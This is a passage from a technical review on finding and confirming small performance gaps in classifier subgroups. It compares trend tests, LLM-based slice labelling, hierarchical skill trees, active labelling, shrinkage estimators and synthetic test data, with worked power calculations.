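where q is the error rate inside the slice and p the rate outside. This is the dilution formula with c in place of purity, and its slope is the error gap itself. Suppose the rates are 15% and 10%, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Three ways of using the scores then need very different amounts of data for 80% power.

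| Test | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Trend over all scores | 4,100 |
| Error rate above 0.5 compared with below 0.5 | 5,500 |
| Trend among scores above 0.5 only | 36,000 |

Testing the full trend needs about a quarter less data than using a cutoff. GH-ESD loses this advantage because it ignores scores below 0.5, which include irrelevant objects and false matches, and so compares only probable members with more probable ones. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, the full trend and the cutoff are effectively the same test, and the scores above 0.5 vary too little to show much of a trend.

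The slope threshold doesn't suit weak slices either. A slope of 0.2 corresponds to a 20-point gap, and a 5-point gap gives only 0.05. Because the method takes the steepest window, a weak slice could still pass, but so could a group with nothing wrong. If a window holds five objects scored 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector gets only the last one wrong, the slope is 20. The paper also tries a rank correlation, which must be at least 0.5 and statistically significant. In the example with the 5-point gap, the correlation between score and error would be about 0.04.

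The approach works well for larger failures. Trend testing improved F1 by an average of 3.7% over error-rate thresholds, and 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the known failures, compared with 71% for HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. Precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63. But the benchmark was favourable because its builders replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the known slices, which removed the ordinary errors that would make a weak slice harder to detect.

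### Labelling every member of a stated group

A description is useful for testing only if someone can find the examples that fit it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that finds them. The user types a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes/no question. A strong language model can answer the question for eight sample texts. A cheaper model then uses those answers as worked examples to label the whole dataset. Labelling 6,000 online comments this way cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

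Yang and colleagues compared the results with existing labels for 26 slices in four text datasets. The best setup, in which a person edited the questions, had an average F1 of 75.9%, and the best fully automatic setup averaged 71.6%. The classifier under test did significantly worse in seven of the 26 slices than overall. The automatic version flagged all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

Some of these gaps were small, so this is one of the few tests on real weak slices, although the user had to name each slice in advance. The table shows the gap between a toxicity classifier's accuracy on each of four groups of comments and its 93.5% accuracy on the whole collection.

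| Comments about | Share of data | Gap with crowdworkers' labels (points) | Gap with SemSlicer's labels (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.9% | 6.2 | 4.1 | With both |
| Muslims | 1.2% | 6.2 | 5.0 | With both |
| Men | 2.5% | 4.2 | 2.8 | With neither |
| Christians | 2.3% | 1.6 | −0.3 | With neither |

Automatic labelling shrank the measured gap in all four groups, as expected from dilution, and eliminated it for comments about Christians. But the crowdworkers' labels are imperfect too. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had wrongly included according to those labels, and judged that 24 did belong. Current language models would probably label more accurately than the ones they used.

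Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags are unlikely to alter a slice's average performance. That is reasonable for a 20-point gap in a large group, but wrong tags matter more in small groups. Suppose a labeller correctly tags 90% of a slice's members and wrongly tags 5% of everything else. If the slice is 20% of the data, 82% of the tagged group belongs to it, and a 3-point gap shrinks to about 2.5 points. If the slice is 3% of the data, only 36% of the tagged group belongs to it, and the gap shrinks to about 1.1 points.

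The wording of a subgroup's description also matters. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance, and a second run with that phrase worked much better. Such revisions are sensible, but a tester who rewords a description after seeing the error rates should count the new version as another test.

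### Pooling related groups in a tree

Several small subgroups may share a weakness that none of them is large enough to reveal. Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree arranges test questions in a tree so that a tester can examine both narrow skills and the broader skills that contain them. A language model writes a phrase describing the skill each question requires. EvalTree embeds these phrases and repeatedly splits them into two to ten clusters, using the silhouette score to choose the number. A language model then describes each cluster by summarizing the clusters below it.

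The tree doesn't depend on the tested model's answers, so a weak slice is as likely to have its own node as a strong one. At each node, a binomial test checks whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ that the user sets, at the 5% level. Starting from the top, the method reports a node as a weakness if

- it contains at least 5 questions,
- its own accuracy is significantly below τ, and
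- each of its direct children with at least 20 questions is also significantly below τ.

If the search reports a node, it skips that node's descendants. Otherwise, it moves on to the node's children, and it stops when a node is too small.

The condition on the children keeps the method from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. For a weak slice, though, the condition removes most of the benefit of pooling. Suppose a skill has five sub-skills of 80 questions each, the model gets 15% wrong in all of them, and τ is 90%. The test on all 400 questions detects the weakness about 90% of the time. The test on each sub-skill detects it only 31% of the time, so all five tests detect it in about 0.3% of cases. The method will almost never report the parent. It will usually report one or two of the sub-skills, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the others are fine.

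Children with fewer than 20 questions don't have to pass, so very small groups can be pooled. But a node has at most ten children by default, so pooling groups this small gives at most 190 questions, enough to detect the same weakness about two-thirds of the time. A user who cares about weak slices could change the rule to report the parent whenever it passes and its children's error rates are compatible.

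Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of nodes tested, but suggest allowing for it when choosing τ. A stricter τ reduces false alarms but also hides small gaps. They did check the reported weaknesses on new questions, which they assigned to nodes by embedding alone, and accuracy on the questions assigned to the weak nodes was generally below τ.

### Attributes that are not on the list

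All of these methods can find only subgroups that their embedding, vocabulary or list of hypotheses captures. If an embedding doesn't capture differences in image texture between scanners, clustering it won't isolate the X-rays from one scanner. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on text and images from the web may make some groups less likely to be found. Konforti and colleagues expect CB-SLICE to do worse when its concepts are incomplete or wrongly labelled.

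Using several sources of proposals helps somewhat. In *GH-ESD*, hypotheses based on general knowledge scored 0.62 alone, hypotheses based on the images scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. General knowledge will tend to supply failures that people have already written about. A language model asked about collapsed lungs would probably mention chest drains but might well omit a particular scanner.

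Proposals based on a model's mistakes have a different bias, toward strong slices. A strong slice accounts for many of the mistakes, so a person or machine reading them is likely to notice it first. The benchmark used in *GH-ESD* has this bias because three researchers defined its slices by studying errors pooled from several models. They found patterns such as dumpsters that detectors mistake for trucks, but a condition that raised the error rate from 10% to 12% would have been very hard to notice. A tester can avoid this bias by listing candidate subgroups based on the task and a random sample of the data, before looking at which answers were wrong.

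## Collecting more labels and pooling estimates

A tester with a short list of clearly described subgroups may still have too few labelled examples of each to confirm a small performance gap. They can label more examples of the subgroups that look most promising, or get more information from the examples they already have.

### Labelling where the slice is likely to be

Suppose a slice makes up 2% of the data and the tester wants 700 members of it, slightly more than the hospital would need to confirm its 3-point gap with unlimited comparison patients. Random collection would take 35,000 examples (700 / 0.02). If half the candidates returned by a search tool belong to the slice, 1,400 are enough (700 / 0.5). Someone still has to check whether each candidate belongs, but the tool reduces the number of checks from 35,000 to 1,400. With either method, only the 700 members need correct diagnoses,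 as long as membership is checked first.

To yield 700 subgroup members, the unlabelled pool must contain about 35,000 examples if the search tool finds every member, and about 58,000 if it finds only 60% of them. The tool also tends to return the clearest members first, and the model may do better or worse on those than on doubtful ones. Drawing candidates at random from all examples above a score cutoff reduces this problem.

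Singh and colleagues warn that using a small pilot sample to plan a larger one can bias the estimated gap, and they point to a way of combining the two samples that avoids this. Choosing the slice because its error rate looked high in the pilot adds a separate bias. Suppose the true error rate is 15%, but the classifier happened to get 10 of the 40 pilot members wrong. Pooling them with 700 new members, of which it got 105 wrong, raises the measured rate to 15.5%. The distortion is small, but leaving out the 40 pilot members barely reduces precision.

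### Training a detector for the slice

If no search tool exists, a tester can build one by labeling some examples by hand. Zhang, Ijner and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, train a small classifier on a few hand-labeled examples to recognize other members of a slice. The method then picks a new example, and a person labels whether it shows the same pattern of mistake and so belongs to the slice. The method adds that label to the training data and repeats the process until the person has labeled a set number of examples.

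They tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using the existing annotations in place of the person. They represented the comments in two ways, both based on the language model Llama 3.1. One used the raw activations of a late layer, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

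The best rule for choosing the next question was to ask about the example that the membership classifier was least sure about. It beat random selection and rules that aim for a varied set of examples. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of this rule, but for a single yes/no question all three should pick the same example, the one with a probability closest to 50%.

The table shows their best results for one slice, comments with a "disagree" reaction.

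| Representation | Membership classifier | Best accuracy | Membership labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw activations | Linear classifier | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear classifier | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The first row used only 2% of the 12,504 available labels. However, the neural network needed careful tuning, and each figure is the highest test accuracy that a setup reached, so a new user should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The linear classifier learned to recognize comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but some reaction-based slices, such as "disagree" and "sad", improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

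Zhang and colleagues report how accurately the method recognized members of these slices, but not how often the toxicity model failed on them, so some of the slices may have had no error gap. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate. For a slice of that size, a classifier that was right 85.8% of the time on both members and non-members would return a group in which about 60% of the comments were members. That is good enough for a search tool, but the non-members would dilute a small error gap.

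This approach is attractive for weak slices because membership questions can work whatever the size of the gap, provided that the tester also asks about examples the model got right. The tester should use the answers only to train the detector, because the examples that the detector is unsure about are unusual, and their error rate may not be typical of the slice.

### Dividing labels among several groups

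A tester with several candidate groups also has to decide how many labels to collect for each. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that bases this choice on the results so far. The method keeps a probability distribution for each group's accuracy. At each step it draws a random value from every distribution, labels an example from the group with the lowest draw, and updates that group's distribution. Groups that seem to have low accuracy get more labels, but a group with few labels is still chosen occasionally because its distribution is wide.

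They used this to find which of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 possible answers was least reliable. It took 9.3% of the test labels, compared with 96.9% for random labelling. The reduction was much smaller on SVHN, a set of house-number images (82.8% against 90.5%), and on the text collection DBpedia the method needed more labels than random labelling (11.6% against 8.0%).

A search for the worst group gives few labels to a group that is only slightly worse than average. When Ji and colleagues compared pairs of groups instead, they treated differences of up to 5 points as practically equivalent, so the hospital's 3-point gap would count as no difference.

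Labelling the group whose accuracy is most uncertain, whether that accuracy is high or low, would suit weak slices better. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) combines such a rule with a statistical model in which similar groups share information. This method cut the average squared error by 80% compared with existing methods, so a typical error was a little under half as large. An early version smoothed too much, and gave about the same certainty to groups whose numbers of labels differed by orders of magnitude. The researchers corrected this by adding a term that tied certainty to the amount of data.

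### Drawing small groups toward related ones

Sharing information between groups is called partial pooling, or shrinkage, and it requires no new labels. It moves each group's measured error rate toward the rate that related groups would predict, and it moves small groups further. In the notation of error rates, the formula that Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) derive in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* is

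estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (z − m)

where z is the group's measured error rate, m is the predicted rate, σ is the standard error of z, and τ is how far true rates typically lie from the prediction.

Suppose a model gets 15 of a group's 100 members wrong, the predicted rate is 10%, and τ is 2 points. The standard error is about 3 points, so the fraction is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, and the estimate is 10 + 0.31 × 5, or about 11.5%. If the model gets 150 of 1,000 wrong, the fraction rises to 0.82 and the estimate to 14.1%.

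Pooling helps with ranking because small groups often have the highest raw scores. A group with 20 errors in 100 gets a pooled estimate of 13.1%, which puts it below the larger group with the 15% error rate. In Adu Bonsu's intensive-care audit, which measured disagreement between two models, the highest-scoring of 158 subgroups was cardiac patients aged 80 or over, a group too small for adequate statistical power. Only the much broader group of all cardiac patients had both a statistically distinguishable result and adequate power.

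In the simplest version, m is the average over all groups. Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, predicts each group's rate from its attributes. For Hispanic women over 80, it adds separate effects for ethnicity, sex and age, plus a correction for that combination. The fitting procedure penalizes large effects, so the correction stays at or near zero unless the data clearly support it.

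One test of pooling used a model that predicts hospital readmission in people with diabetes. The evaluation sample had 5,000 patients in 32 subgroups, but nearly half of the subgroups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Pooled estimates were substantially closer to the values in the full data than separate estimates were, especially for small subgroups. Confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. With separate estimates, narrowing an interval by 20% would take about 56% more data.

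In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) also pool results from different organizations that use the same model. They trained an income classifier on California data and evaluated it in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. With small samples, pooling typically halved the estimates' error, though it increased the error in two of the 50 places. In a similar experiment on speech recognition, pooling reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 compared with separate estimates.

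### What pooling does to an exceptional group

These improvements are all averages or typical values, and a weak slice may be the group that does not fit the pattern. The table continues the example of a group with 100 members, a predicted rate of 10% and a τ of 2 points. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error in points.

| True error rate | Average pooled estimate | Error of separate estimate | Error of pooled estimate |
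|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 12% | 10.6% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 15% | 11.5% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 13.1% | 4.0 | 7.0 |

When the true rate is 12%, pooling nearly halves the error, but on average it makes a 2-point gap look like 0.6 points. At 15% pooling doesn't help, and at 20% it makes the estimate worse. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased toward understating disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is. When Herlihy and colleagues applied their method to speech recognition systems, it pulled the highest error rates (for Black men) and the lowest (for white women) toward the average. The pull was stronger when they treated the data as 105 speakers instead of 4,282 separate recordings, because this made the groups smaller.

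Pooling works best when many groups share the weakness. If a model does slightly worse on patients without drains at every age and in every hospital, a regression can estimate one drain effect from all of those patients. But if the weakness is limited to older women without drains, the regression has to estimate a separate effect for that combination, mostly from that group's data. In one of Khodak and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from the overall average and the effects of single attributes. Adding effects for pairs of attributes didn't improve the estimates and sometimes made them slightly worse.

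A tester can therefore use pooled estimates to decide where to collect labels, but should confirm an exceptional gap on new data from the group itself.

### Synthetic test data

Testers can also generate synthetic records for a small group. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on the real test set, used it to produce many new records for the small group, and measured the classifier's accuracy on those. They worked mainly with tables of medical and financial records, not images. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell by about 41%, from 20.3 to 11.9. If those figures are percentage points, the remaining error is still about four times the hospital's gap.

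The generator fills in a small group partly from patterns in other groups, so it can erase a gap just as pooling can. It can also create a false gap by mislabeling records, because correct predictions on those records count as errors, as in noisy-label slices. If a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong in every group and the generator mislabels 3% of one group's synthetic records, that group's error rate will appear 2.7 points higher than it is. Generating more records would make this false gap look more certain. To measure the uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and compare their results. The resulting intervals contained the true accuracy more often than those of the other methods they tested. But generators trained on the same few patients can share a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of real examples.

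### Scores instead of right-or-wrong answers

Counting errors ignores how close each decision was. Suppose the hospital's model scores every patient with a collapsed lung and misses those below a cutoff. If the scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, a 5% miss rate puts the cutoff 1.64 standard deviations below its group's average, and an 8% miss rate puts it 1.41 below. Patients without drains therefore score 0.24 standard deviations lower on average. With a very large comparison group, detecting that difference takes 2.8² / 0.24², or about 136 patients without drains, instead of the 640 needed when counting misses.

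This advantage depends on the whole group scoring lower. If instead only 3.5% of patients without drains scored three standard deviations lower, the miss rate would again be about 8%, but the average would fall by only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that drop would take more than 900 patients, so counting misses would be the better test. A lower average may also come from patients whom the model still detects easily, so it justifies investigating a group but doesn't prove an error gap.

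In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) pool information across groups by fitting a statistical model of how a classifier's scores depend on the true label, the patient's group and other facts. They then use the model to calculate measures such as the AUC. In each of six simulated settings, at least one version of their method was more accurate than estimating each group separately, with the largest gains in small groups. But a version without interactions between attributes did worse than separate estimates when the simulated data contained such interactions. In the most complex setting, that version's 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for separate estimates. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the model's fit in each group and using the separate estimate where the fit is poor.

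A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. Computing it requires no true labels, so a tester can compare confidence between groups in a large unlabelled pool. The comparison is reliable if the classifier is calibrated in both groups, meaning, for example, that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Ji and colleagues used average confidence as a starting estimate of accuracy and gave it the weight of two labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, this cut the typical error in the accuracy estimates from 30.7 to 15.0 points when each class had about two real labels, even though the classifier was poorly calibrated. With ten labels per class, the error fell only from 13.3 to 10.9 points. Confirming a weak slice takes hundreds of labels, so a starting estimate worth two more would hardly matter.

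Miscalibration that barely affects a rough first estimate can still hide an accuracy gap of a few points between groups. If a model is 95% confident in both groups but right only 92% of the time in one of them, comparing confidence won't reveal the lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 classifier, the less accurate classes also tended to be less well calibrated, so confidence was least reliable for the groups with the most errors.

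Cross-entropy loss uses the true label, so it registers confident mistakes, but it depends on both the error rate and overconfidence. Suppose a model gets 10% of inputs wrong in each of two groups. On its mistakes, it gives the correct label a probability of 40% in the first group and 1% in the second. The mistakes then add 0.09 to the average loss in the first group and 0.46 in the second. Recalibrating the model separately in each group would make its confidence and loss easier to compare, but accurate recalibration requires labelled examples from the slice, which the tester lacks.
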